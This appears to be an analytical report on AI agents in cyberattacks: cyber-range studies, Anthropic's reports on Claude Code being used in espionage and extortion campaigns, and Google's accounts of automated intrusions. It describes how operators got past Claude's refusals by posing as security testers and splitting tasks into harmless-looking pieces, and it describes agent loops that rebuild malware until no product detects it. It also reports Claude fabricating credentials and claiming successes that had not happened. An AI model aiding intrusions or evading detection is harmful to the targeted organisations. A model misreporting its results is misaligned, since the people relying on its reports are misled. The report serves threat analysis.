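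These scores are already old, since GPT-5.5 is from the spring of 2026. Two hours is also short compared with the 15 hours GPT-6.2 Astra typically took on Zero Energy. In that range, the newer models were good at combining findings from different systems, so the second weakness has probably shrunk. It is harder to say whether they have also become better at choosing where to look, or just have the time and tokens to look everywhere.

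### Three kinds of adaptation

These tests involve three quite different kinds of setback, but people often describe an agent that succeeds after any of them as adapting.

Suppose an agent logs in to a machine and the connection drops. If the agent finds out what went wrong and logs in again, it has recovered from a failed step. The network has not changed, so the agent's information about it is still accurate.

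Suppose the machine accepts logins from only one other machine, and the agent looks for a way to reach that one. Even if this barrier is strong, it stays the same while the agent studies it, so the agent can try a hundred ideas and needs only one to work.

In the third case, a defender notices the login, changes the password and starts to watch the neighbouring machines. The agent now has to react to an opponent, so something it learned an hour ago may no longer be true, and the defender may learn more from each further attempt. Patience can be a disadvantage because it gives the defender time too.

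There is good evidence that agents can recover from failed steps. An agent could hardly work for 15 hours on Zero Energy without doing so, and AISI saw agents repair their own tools. In AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 failed to break into a service with a ready-made tool in one run and succeeded in another by writing its own. The agent that succeeded didn't know about the failure, so this shows how much runs vary and isn't evidence of how an agent handles a setback.

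The evidence on fixed barriers has also been strong since Zero Energy, at least for the kind AISI built. The evidence for that kind comes from two closely related models and one network, and the router fault removed one of the barriers.

Evidence on opponents is thin, and much of what looks like it turns out to concern barriers.

### Defences that respond

Blocking software is a borderline case because it responds automatically but can still work much like a fixed barrier. Some of the AgentCyberRange networks had antivirus software that detected and removed files the agents had placed. The agents changed the files and quickly regained their access. The software applied the same rules every time, so the agents only had to find something the rules didn't cover.

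The agents repeatedly set off decoy services, which existed only to reveal intruders, and left warnings in the logs. In some networks, a simulated defender also reacted to suspicious behaviour, such as repeated failed logins. Liu and colleagues concluded that working quietly and with discipline was still an open challenge for the agents.

Newer models may not be much better at evasion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on single challenges. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in network attack simulation and 52% in evasion, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 51%. On Zero Energy, one of these models finished every run and the other finished none. Greater skill at evasion apparently didn't cause that difference, and there was no security team to evade. Irregular also found no successful attacks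 by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets.

A defender is a real opponent only if it can change its plans. According to *COHORT* (2026), automated defenders include scripts that carry out fixed actions, planners, systems trained by trial and error, and language models. Beating a script is much like getting around a barrier. Tests in which language models both attack and defend are more informative.

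In attack-and-defence contests, AI agents attack and defend at the same time. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study of such contests that found no statistically significant difference between the performance of attacking and defending agents. The two sides may still have differed, and the contests used much simpler infrastructure than a company network.

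Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, most of whom work for the security company Alias Robotics, went further and ran the same attacks with and without a defending agent. Claude Opus 4.6 played the attacker, and in these comparisons it was the defender as well:

| Network | Without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | Attacker captured every flag | None, with the best defensive strategy |
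| 30 machines | Attacker captured every flag | None, with the best defensive strategy |
| Military intelligence scenario | Attacker took all 16 machines | None |
| Company scenario | Attacker took 11 of 13 machines | 45% fewer machines, at a third of the speed |

This result is not clearly a win for active defence, because the defender both secured the machines, for example by changing passwords and closing off services, and watched for the attacker and responded. Securing the machines makes the network a stronger barrier, but still a fixed one. On a range with only a few planted weaknesses, closing one of them may end the attack before the defender has to respond to the attacker.

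In both scenarios of the same study, preparation seems to have mattered more than quick detection. In the company scenario, a smaller model made by Alias Robotics detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 had, but the attacker still took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The smaller model hadn't changed the passwords and had locked itself out of part of its own defences. In the military scenario it did as well as Opus, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the result there to security measures already in place.

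*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, included more runs. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a company network ten times and a military network ten times, imitating five known hacking groups and facing two different defending models. The defender got a 30-minute head start, and then both sides worked for about five and a half hours. Claude compromised the company network in all ten runs, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. On the military network, all ten runs ended in a win for the defender or a stalemate.

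The 20 runs covered only two networks. The outcome depended on the network, and changing the attacker's style or the defending model never reversed it. The networks also differed in difficulty even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues cite earlier work in which an unopposed attacker needed about 4 hours to take over the company network and about 48 hours to take over the military one. An attacker with five and a half hours would therefore not have been expected to take over the whole military network even if it had been undefended.

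Balassone and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't have changed the results, because the attackers had run out of workable routes and were scanning the same systems over and over. If so, the attackers kept going without coming up with anything new, which is perhaps the most direct evidence in these tests of how an agent behaves when a network's defences hold. However, the model was Claude Opus 4.6, which completed only half of The Last Ones on average in AISI's tests.

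The ten successes also do not by themselves show that the attacker reacted to the defender, because an attacker that gets ahead and stays ahead can win without reacting. To show a reaction, testers would need runs in which the defender took away something the attacker was relying on, and the attacker noticed and changed its plan. They could also compare a defender that responds to the attacker with one that takes the same actions at fixed times. If the attacker did equally well against both, testers would have little reason to think it was responding to an opponent.

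None of the contests described here included GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, and none had a human security team defending the network. AISI wrote in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has protective software but no real-time incident response yet.

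## The 2025 espionage campaign run largely through Claude

Real attacks take place on networks whose owners are trying to keep intruders out, which a cyber range can only imitate. But no investigator sees a whole attack, because the company that runs the model sees the requests to the model, the victim sees some of what happened on its own network, and the attackers publish nothing.

The best-known case came to light in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code. It attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In the ten days after it noticed the activity, it mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified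 affected organisations.

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

### Who decided what

The attackers built a framework that connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools. An operator entered a target, and the framework set instances of Claude to work on it, handling several targets at once. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators pretended to be employees of security companies testing a client's defences. They also split the work into pieces that looked harmless on their own and spread them over many accounts.

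Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Listed each target's systems and possible weaknesses | Whether to go further |
| 3. Testing weaknesses | Wrote and tested attack code, then reported | Whether to break in |
| 4. Moving through the network | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, and on which sensitive systems |
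| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value | What to take and keep |
| 6. Documentation | Kept records throughout the campaign | Nothing |

Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that after reconnaissance, Claude sent its list of systems to a person and didn't start testing them until that person had reviewed the list.

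That makes five decisions per target, which fits the "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign" in Anthropic's shorter public summary. A "campaign" here seems to mean the attack on one organisation. Thirty complete campaigns would require 120 to 180 decisions, but most of these attacks failed, so the real number was probably much lower.

Some of the decisions may have been quick approvals. Klein's examples of what the operators wrote at these points range from "Yes, continue" to "Oh, that doesn’t look right, Claude, are you sure?" (Technology Magazine, 2026). The second is a correction, so the operators were at least sometimes reading the results critically.

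Graham told Congress that the attack "fundamentally required a human operator" at these points. The attackers' setup did require one, but Claude might have been able to continue without one. Breaking into a government agency can expose a spying operation, so a spy agency might want a person to decide whether to go ahead, however capable the agent was.

### The extortion case before it

Anthropic presented the campaign as an escalation from a case it had published three months earlier in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). In that case, a criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002 had used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

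The criminal kept a cover story and a list of preferred methods in a file that Claude Code loaded in every session. According to the November report, people were still "very much in the loop" directing that operation, while GTG-1002's operators intervened much less often and attacked on a larger scale.

In August, however, Anthropic had written that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions" in the extortion case, including which data to steal and how to word the demands. Claude also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to ask for. In an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, Klein said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

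Both descriptions could be accurate. A person can sit at the keyboard and give each instruction while the agent decides how to carry it out. But Claude may have made more of the decisions in the extortion case, because GTG-1002's operators made the final choice of data themselves. The clearly new part of the espionage campaign was its framework, which ran many attacks in parallel without a person in each session.

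### Where the 80 to 90 percent comes from

Anthropic inferred the figure from the speed, number and pattern of the requests, and has not published a count of actions or decisions from which anyone could recalculate it. It has also described what the percentage measures in several ways:

- The full report gives AI 80 to 90% of the "tactical work" and people 10 to 20% of the "total effort".
- The public summary gives AI 80 to 90% of "the campaign".
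- Graham's written testimony refers to tasks, and the spoken version to work that people previously had to do.
- In SiliconANGLE's *Mythos remains a mystery as security world faces rising threats* (2026), the figure refers to actions.

These measures can differ a lot, as they did in the database move. The word "tactical" also excludes the choice of targets and the other strategic decisions that people made.

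The speed of the requests is good evidence that people weren't typing them. At the peak, the attackers' accounts made thousands of requests, often several per second. The public summary originally said thousands *per second*. Anthropic corrected this the next day, but Technology Magazine was still repeating the error in January. Even the correct rate is slower than it sounds when spread over many targets. Five requests per second across 30 targets would be one request every six seconds for each.

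Speed is weak evidence of who chose the steps, though, because a script that works through a fixed list can send requests just as fast as an agent that plans its own work. Anthropic also noticed that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than giving advice. This is better evidence of what Claude was doing, but not of who decided that it should.

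The full report includes two examples with times, which allow a rough check:

| Example | Claude's work | Human work | Human share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 1 to 14% |
| Extracting data from a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 1 to 14% |

The extremes combine the shortest review with the longest run, or the longest review with the shortest run. If longer runs also took longer to review, human review took about 3 to 5% of the time. The examples therefore give Claude a larger share than Anthropic's overall estimate does, possibly because the estimate includes human work that the examples leave out.

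Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the whole system and took a lot of human effort. The operators also had to check Claude's results, and it is unclear whether the few minutes in the examples cover that. If a four-hour run needed an hour of checking, the human share for that run would be 20%. Anthropic can see only what passes through Claude, so its records would not include hours that an operator spent reading stolen documents or repairing a server.

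Claude's share would be higher if the work were measured by how long people would take to do it. Graham preliminarily estimated that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator, which would be 91% of an eleven-person effort. His estimate doesn't independently support the 80 to 90% figure, since it comes from the same investigators and presumably the same logs.

The failed attacks probably also raised Claude's share of the work. Most attacks ended before anyone had to decide what data to take, so reconnaissance, which Claude did almost alone, would make up much of the total. An operation that succeeded more often might have needed more human work per target.

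The 80 to 90% figure is believable as Claude's share of the hands-on work once the framework existed, but no published evidence supports it as Claude's share of the decisions.

### What kept the operation going for days

Anthropic says Claude kept "persistent operational context across sessions spanning multiple days", so nobody had to reconstruct what had already happened. But in the same report, Anthropic describes Claude as an "execution engine" inside a larger system, whose orchestration software "maintained attack state, managed phase transitions" and combined results from different sessions.

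The continuity between sessions had to come from stored text. The framework may have saved some of that text automatically, while the rest depended on what Claude chose to write down. If the framework gave each new session the current state and the next task, a resumed attack is better evidence of well-built software than of Claude's persistence.

It is also unclear who divided the work into steps. According to the full report, the framework used Claude to break complex attacks into tasks for subagents, but according to the public summary, the attackers did this. Perhaps the attackers wrote the broad phases into the software and Claude filled in the details. Whoever divided the work did much of the planning, so the answer strongly affects whether Claude can be called the main actor.

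The secrecy makes it harder to say that Claude kept to a goal. The attackers gave it small tasks without the wider context, and it couldn't pursue an objective it hadn't been told about. The Claude instances may have persisted in what they took to be a test of a company's defences, which involves many of the same technical steps, but the aim of gathering intelligence for a government stayed with the operators and their software.

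*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) also suggests that the framework mattered. It compares 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 known attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. Guru and colleagues attribute the higher score to how the group used an agent to chain the techniques together. Since people built the software that made this possible, the comparison supports a large role for both the people and the AI.

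### Useful records with false entries

Claude kept structured text files on the systems it had discovered, the logins and data it had collected, the methods it had used and the progress of each attack. Anthropic reports that these files helped operators hand work to each other, resume after interruptions and decide what to do next. The group apparently also passed its continuing access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted.

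If people did use the files this way, the files count as self-documentation. Anthropic doesn't describe a session that resumed from them, so readers can't tell how much a new instance relied on the files and how much on the framework's own state. The files also aren't good evidence of Claude's initiative. According to the public summary, the attackers "had Claude produce" the documentation, which suggests that they asked for it.

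The full report found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have logins that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. According to Graham, it also reported successes that had not happened.

Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. An operator can test a login by trying it, but recognising that a supposedly secret document is already public takes knowledge of the subject, and a team given the document with an enthusiastic summary might not think to check. Anthropic hasn't published an error rate or said whether false entries passed from one team to the next. It calls the errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, since people had to validate every result.

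### Choosing the next step, and getting past obstacles

The report contains better evidence that Claude used its findings from one stage in the next. In one successful intrusion, it discovered internal services, mapped the network and identified the most valuable systems. It also worked out which logins opened which services, and later picked out the accounts with the most privileges. The operators could not have included any of this in their instructions, because they did not know beforehand what the network contained.

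However, some of these steps require less planning than they seem to. A simple script could try every login on every system and list what each one opens. A reasoned choice of which system to attack first would be stronger evidence of planning. Anthropic says that Claude made such choices within the phases, but it hasn't published the reasoning or the operators' messages, which readers would need to rule out human steering.

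This use of a model was still unusual. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) that Guru and colleagues studied used a model to move between machines inside a network. Most accounts used one for preparation, such as writing malicious software.

There is much less evidence that Claude changed its methods when blocked. The framework adapted later requests to what Claude had discovered, but the report doesn't describe a case in which one route failed and Claude worked out why and chose another. It also doesn't explain why most of the attacks failed. Claude might have tried many routes and run out of ideas, or the operators might have moved on to an easier target after the first setback.

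In a clearer example from the extortion case, Claude Code supplied new ways to disguise the criminal's tools after security software detected them. But it isn't clear whether Claude identified the problem itself or the criminal told it.

### The dispute over the report

Many security researchers were sceptical. They most often complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been on their networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told readers on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing they could act on. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a consultant called Kostas T described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value", and a specialist who goes by djnn objected that hardly any of the information was verifiable.

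Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it had agreements with. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI companies. Private sharing would help the recipients protect themselves, but it doesn't let anyone else check the account, and none of the recipients seems to have published its own findings. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic didn't answer its technical questions.

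Anthropic could have been more open about the campaign. The Stack points out that a month earlier, the security company Volexity had published indicators for another group that it believed was using language models. Volexity based this belief partly on the group's pace and some nonsensical decisions.

But indicators alone wouldn't settle how much of the work Claude did. They could confirm an intrusion, but ten people using the same tools might leave similar traces. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked for information more relevant to Claude's role: how often people had to intervene, where the model made things up and which tasks AI had really accelerated.

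That last question also affects the time estimates. Suppose Claude starts a standard scanning program with one command and the program runs for an hour. Anthropic might count that hour as autonomous AI work in its table, although the scan would take just as long if a person started it.

Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report "marketing guff". Anthropic does have an interest in the story. The report recommends that security teams use AI for defence, and Anthropic sells AI. On the other hand, the report also told customers that spies had used its product for days and that the product had invented results, which is not an obvious way to advertise it. (LeCun's employer had an interest too,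 since it released open models.)

Some people also doubted the attribution to China. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to notice them, and suggested that they might have wanted the publicity. Anthropic's public evidence includes similarities to earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and activity that followed Chinese office hours, lunch breaks and holidays. China's Foreign Ministry said Anthropic had made accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. The attackers' identity wouldn't change how the work was divided between people and Claude.

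Beaumont and others also objected that the attackers had used existing tools and invented nothing. Anthropic agrees that the tools were mostly standard, and Graham testified that the techniques were too. This is a good reason to doubt that the attacks were hard to detect. It has less bearing on autonomy, because someone who uses standard tools to break into a network still carries out the break-in.

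The low success rate is harder to interpret. Ars Technica asked in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) whether the hackers would have had more success with traditional methods. If a "handful" of the 30 targeted organisations means four or five, about one attack in seven succeeded. Nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same targets. Even if it had succeeded twice as often, the attackers might have preferred AI if it let one operator do the work of ten.

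Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked in the same article why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else gets refusals and nonsense. The 90% figure is Claude's share of the work, not how often it complied or succeeded, and the attackers got plenty of nonsense too. Tentler also doubted that a model could get through such a long chain of tasks. That doubt was reasonable in 2025 but is harder to defend now, because less than a year later agents were taking over the research section of AISI's hardened network without human help. Their success makes Anthropic's account more plausible, but it doesn't show what an older model did in September 2025.

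### What has come out since

Much of the apparent later confirmation traces back to Anthropic. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, repeats Anthropic's description of the case. Klein and two others wrote the comparison of 832 accounts. Its risk score partly measures how much the model contributed, so a high score can't independently confirm that contribution.

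Some outside experts have accepted the account. Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026) reports that Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, used the case in a talk as evidence that AI-enabled attacks already work. His judgement carries some weight, but he drew on Anthropic's report and doesn't seem to have added new evidence.

Congress heard from Graham rather than from a victim or an outside investigator. The invitation, published in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), described the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". That wording is more cautious than Anthropic's "AI-orchestrated" and probably more accurate, because people chose the targets, built the framework and decided when to break in. Klein himself told CyberScoop that the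 operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

The best outside evidence concerns a different operation. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* describes logs and instruction files recovered from attackers' servers, with timestamps from June 2026. A DeepSeek model did the reasoning, and Claude Code was the software that carried out the steps. The files show that attackers build systems of this kind, but not how GTG-1002 divided its work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that such systems have since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

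## Later campaigns and adaptation to detection

The 2025 campaign left little evidence of whether Claude could change its methods when blocked. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report provides more evidence. It describes operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked them as "the most notable and novel threat activity" it had found, so they aren't typical. The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic saw no cyberattacks with the stronger Fable and Mythos models.

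In five of the operations, agents worked with little supervision for at least part of the time. (GTG is Anthropic's label for groups that misuse AI.)

| Group | Operators | Reported times | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Spies with apparent links to the Russian state | Several days studying one stolen product | Chose each target, revised the agents' instructions |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | One month for over a dozen possible software flaws | Built the workflows, used the results, took part in intrusions |
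| GTG-50014 | Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters collective | 34 hours for one data theft, 3 hours for one takeover | Set broad goals |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminals | 4 days for 30 companies | Set the scope for each target |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | About a month | Built tools, gave the agents tasks |

### Rebuilding tools until nothing detects them

GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. Anthropic considers its activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. Spies normally lose a tool once security products learn to recognise it, and writing a new one takes time. This group handed the job to agents, which worked in a loop:

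1. Agents check whether any security product recognises the group's tools.
2. If one does, agents change the tool and rebuild it.
3. They check again, and repeat this until no product recognises the tool.
4. The new version goes to a server, ready for use.

Here, unlike in the extortion case of 2025, it is clear that agents noticed the problem as well as fixing it.

But the people who designed the workflow had set the agents to continue until nothing detected the tool, so some of the persistence was built in. The workflows ran on "skills", which are written instructions that Claude Code loads for a particular kind of task. The agents adapted the tools themselves, while the human operator, according to Anthropic, stepped in mainly to refine the skills.

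How much the model contributed inside the loop depends on how it chose its changes. An ordinary program can produce variants of a file and test each one until something passes, without working out why the others failed. An agent that works out what the security product recognised should do better against one it hasn't been tested against. Anthropic reports that the group used Claude to "systematically identify, modify and redeploy" the detected parts. That sounds more like diagnosis than trial and error, but Anthropic doesn't give an example, a number of attempts or a failure rate.

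It would also help to know how often the operator had to step in. Suppose security products detected the group's tools 40 times in a month. If the agents dealt with 38 of these detections alone, they did most of the adaptation. But if the operator had to revise the skills after every fourth detection, the workflow relied more on regular human maintenance.

A security product is mostly a fixed barrier, as in the tests on simulated networks, and here agents can try to get past it as often as they like without alerting anyone at the target. Over weeks it becomes more like an opponent, because its maker keeps adding detections. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now get around new detections faster than defenders can write them, but it has no measurements of either side's speed. The argument is also about products that recognise known tools, so it doesn't show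 that agents can hide from a security team that is watching what an intruder does.

The intrusions were less autonomous than the upkeep of the tools. A human operator made each targeting decision and directed Claude as it moved through the victims' networks. Some smaller jobs, such as renewing stolen access and copying files from victims' cloud storage, ran on a schedule with nobody involved.

This campaign reportedly lasted 130 days, but that figure is not in the text of Anthropic's report or in CyberScoop's detailed summary, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. It fits within the nine months the report covers, but that doesn't confirm it. Even if the figure is right, it measures how long the campaign lasted, not how long the agents worked. An agent that spent an hour repairing a tool twice a week would work less than 40 hours in 130 days.

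### Campaign memory and agents on a timer

GTG-10007 ran several lines of work at once, including break-ins, reconnaissance of foreign governments and a search for unknown flaws in security products. A lead agent often divided a job among many subagents. The group saved its target lists, stolen logins, standing instructions and the state of each attack so a new session could resume a campaign partway through.

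Anthropic describes how later steps used some of these records, which it didn't do for the files from the 2025 campaign. In the search for flaws, an agent accumulated knowledge and used it to form new hypotheses. The workflow then wrote attack code and tested it on copies of the product in a lab, revising it until it worked. In reconnaissance, the findings of each sweep went into the project's memory and widened the next. This is good evidence of self-documentation, though the workflow's instructions to the agents probably included keeping the records. It is also unclear how much the memory helped, since there are no comparable sessions without it.

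Another thirteen agents collected public material on a schedule, for example from US military websites. A timer started each run, so the agents kept working while their owners were away, but a run could be short and unrelated to the one before it. An unattended system that repeats a job for months therefore doesn't necessarily show persistence.

The group targeted about 50 organisations, and Anthropic describes three cases in which the group stole data or gained access to internal systems. People were most involved in building the workflows, using their output and taking part in intrusions. The AI worked more independently when finding flaws, which it did mostly in the attackers' own lab, where no defender could respond.

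### Thirty-four hours and thirty companies

GTG-50014 consists of several criminals with their own tools and methods. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Over about 34 hours, the attacker then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens (digital passes that keep users logged in) from over 40 companies' accounts. Anthropic writes that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work."

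That works out at about one set of tokens a minute, but the rate is a poor measure of how many decisions the agents made, because a single command can copy thousands of tokens if they sit in one database. Reaching the database would have been the hard part, and Anthropic doesn't describe those steps or say what it counted as work. It also doesn't make clear whether the 34 hours cover the whole break-in or only the copying.

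A shorter attack by the same criminal network is better evidence of chained stages. It went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. This kind of escalation usually means finding out what each new permission allows before choosing the next step.

According to Anthropic, the operators often didn't understand the systems they were attacking. They gave the AI a general goal, such as using a login or retrieving certain data, and left it to explore the system and keep trying until it was done. This supports calling the AI the main actor in those intrusions, because a person who doesn't understand a network is unlikely to have chosen the steps through it. But some of the criminals' impressive feats didn't involve an agent's judgement. One of them downloaded 1.8 million phone apps and searched them for passwords, which an ordinary script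 can do.

GTG-50020 had the more ambitious goal of getting access to an unreleased Claude model. After stealing login keys from one AI company, the attackers used similar techniques against about 30 others in four days, changing them slightly for each. They tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, and all failed.

The four-day campaign consisted of many similar jobs that agents could do in parallel, so it shows that they can work on many targets at once more than that they can carry out a long series of steps. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 30 attacks succeeded. It is also unclear whether the agents or the criminals came up with the dozen routes to the unreleased model, so the persistence may have been the criminals'.

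The failure isn't strong evidence of the agents' limits either. The attackers stole keys from Anthropic's customers but never got into its own systems, so the model may have been out of reach by those routes, even for a skilled human team.

Anthropic places GTG-50014, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 at the most autonomous end of its scale, where agents work on several victims for hours or days with minimal human input. But it labels one of GTG-50020's two attack workflows "human-directed" and doesn't say which one the group used against the 30 companies. Across all the cases, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they stole. Several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step.

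### Checking for false findings

Claude's invented results meant that people had to check its work in the 2025 campaign. Some of the later groups built checks into their workflows:

- GTG-10007 instructed the agents looking for flaws to require evidence.
- GTG-50020's workflow retested each finding before adding it to a report.
- GTG-50029 gave subagents the job of vetting findings from different AI models.

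If such checks work, they remove one reason to keep a person involved. They should work best for simple tests, such as whether a login opens an account, and are less likely to catch an agent that exaggerates the value of a stolen document. Anthropic gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell whether the groups solved the problem or only noticed it.

### How typical are these campaigns?

Guru and colleagues' comparison of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 is a useful corrective to studying only remarkable attackers, because it includes ordinary ones too. Two thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, and 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network. 84% used it for help with avoiding detection. In most cases this probably meant asking for code that is harder to recognise, which is very different from a system that monitors and repairs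 its own tools.

Anthropic writes in its September report that AI directly carried out or orchestrated a majority of the operations described there. This is compatible with the finding that 93.5% of accounts never used AI to move between machines. If Anthropic had picked its five most interesting cases from the 54 accounts that did, all five would have shown AI at work inside a network.

The larger study doesn't measure autonomy, though, so it can't replace the case reports. Guru and colleagues sorted 13,873 observed actions into the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The catalogue has no category for an agent that links the stages of an attack or changes its plan without being told, so the study can't show how many of the 832 accounts had a workflow like GTG-20006's. Knowing that 80% of the accounts used Claude Code doesn't show this either, because Claude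 Code can run unattended or ask a person to approve every action.

Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts because there was enough detail about their activity to classify it, so these aren't a random sample of misuse either. Accounts that did more presumably left more detail. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They see a real shift towards work inside victims' networks, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

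### What Google and others have seen

An attacker who never uses Claude won't appear in Anthropic's data. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series of reports that appears every few months, covers other models and draws on a wider range of evidence. Google can see misuse of its own model, Gemini, and its Mandiant unit investigates break-ins at the victims. The series shows a similar trend over the past year:

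- In November 2025, Google reported that attackers had begun to deploy AI-enabled malware that changes its behaviour while it runs.
- In February 2026, Google still described mostly gains in productivity, in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware.
- In May, Google found that attackers mostly used models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. But one group with suspected links to China ran agents against a Japanese technology company. The agents kept a lasting record of the systems they found and switched between tools on their own.
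- In September came a criminal who had planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours, as ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* relates.
- In November, Google announced what its analysts believe is the first attack run by AI from end to end.

The six-hour theft had a similar division of labour to Anthropic's cases. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the criminal first broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then assembled the agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. The agents followed prepared playbooks to search for logins and fixed problems without an operator. Solving problems that the playbooks didn't cover would be adaptation by the model, but the published details don't show whether the agents did this.

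Google's November case goes further. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that watches widely used software for security fixes, works out what flaw each one repairs, then writes an attack and launches it against those who haven't updated yet. The system combines several agents and models. Its known targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education.

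Google claims that no person took part at any stage of the intrusion. Someone still had to set the system up, and a configuration file includes instructions for where the user should enter access keys. Mancini (2026), in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, reports that Google places the current threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. The two descriptions are consistent if the operator starts the system and then leaves it alone.

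On that reading, agents were the main actor in each break-in, and the evidence for this is stronger than in any of Anthropic's cases. The case is weaker evidence of planning over a long operation, because the system repeats a fixed sequence that somebody designed, and a break-in at one website can be short. The agents reason about each new flaw, but they don't have to decide what kind of operation to run.

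In July 2026 Microsoft published a report on a method of theft and malware delivery that Anthropic says GTG-20006 used through hotel Wi-Fi. The report is some outside evidence that the attacks happened, but it doesn't establish how much of the work Claude did. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) reports that the security company Bitdefender examined seven families of malware from a Chinese espionage group and concluded that the group was using AI to expand its collection.

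Malware can contain signs that a model helped write it. In May, for example, Google identified one attack program as AI-assisted partly because it included textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. But a person could have asked a model for that program and done everything else by hand. A sample also doesn't show that anyone used it in an attack. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* reports that the security firm ESET at first mistook the university's research prototype for an active threat.

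### Missing attacks and missing comparisons

Model providers may now see less of an operation than they used to. The system in Google's November case used leading commercial models and models on the attackers' own computers. A commercial provider would see only the requests sent to its own models, and nobody outside the group would see those sent to the attackers' local models. An estimate like "80 to 90 percent", based on one provider's logs, would be even harder to make for such a system than for the 2025 campaign.

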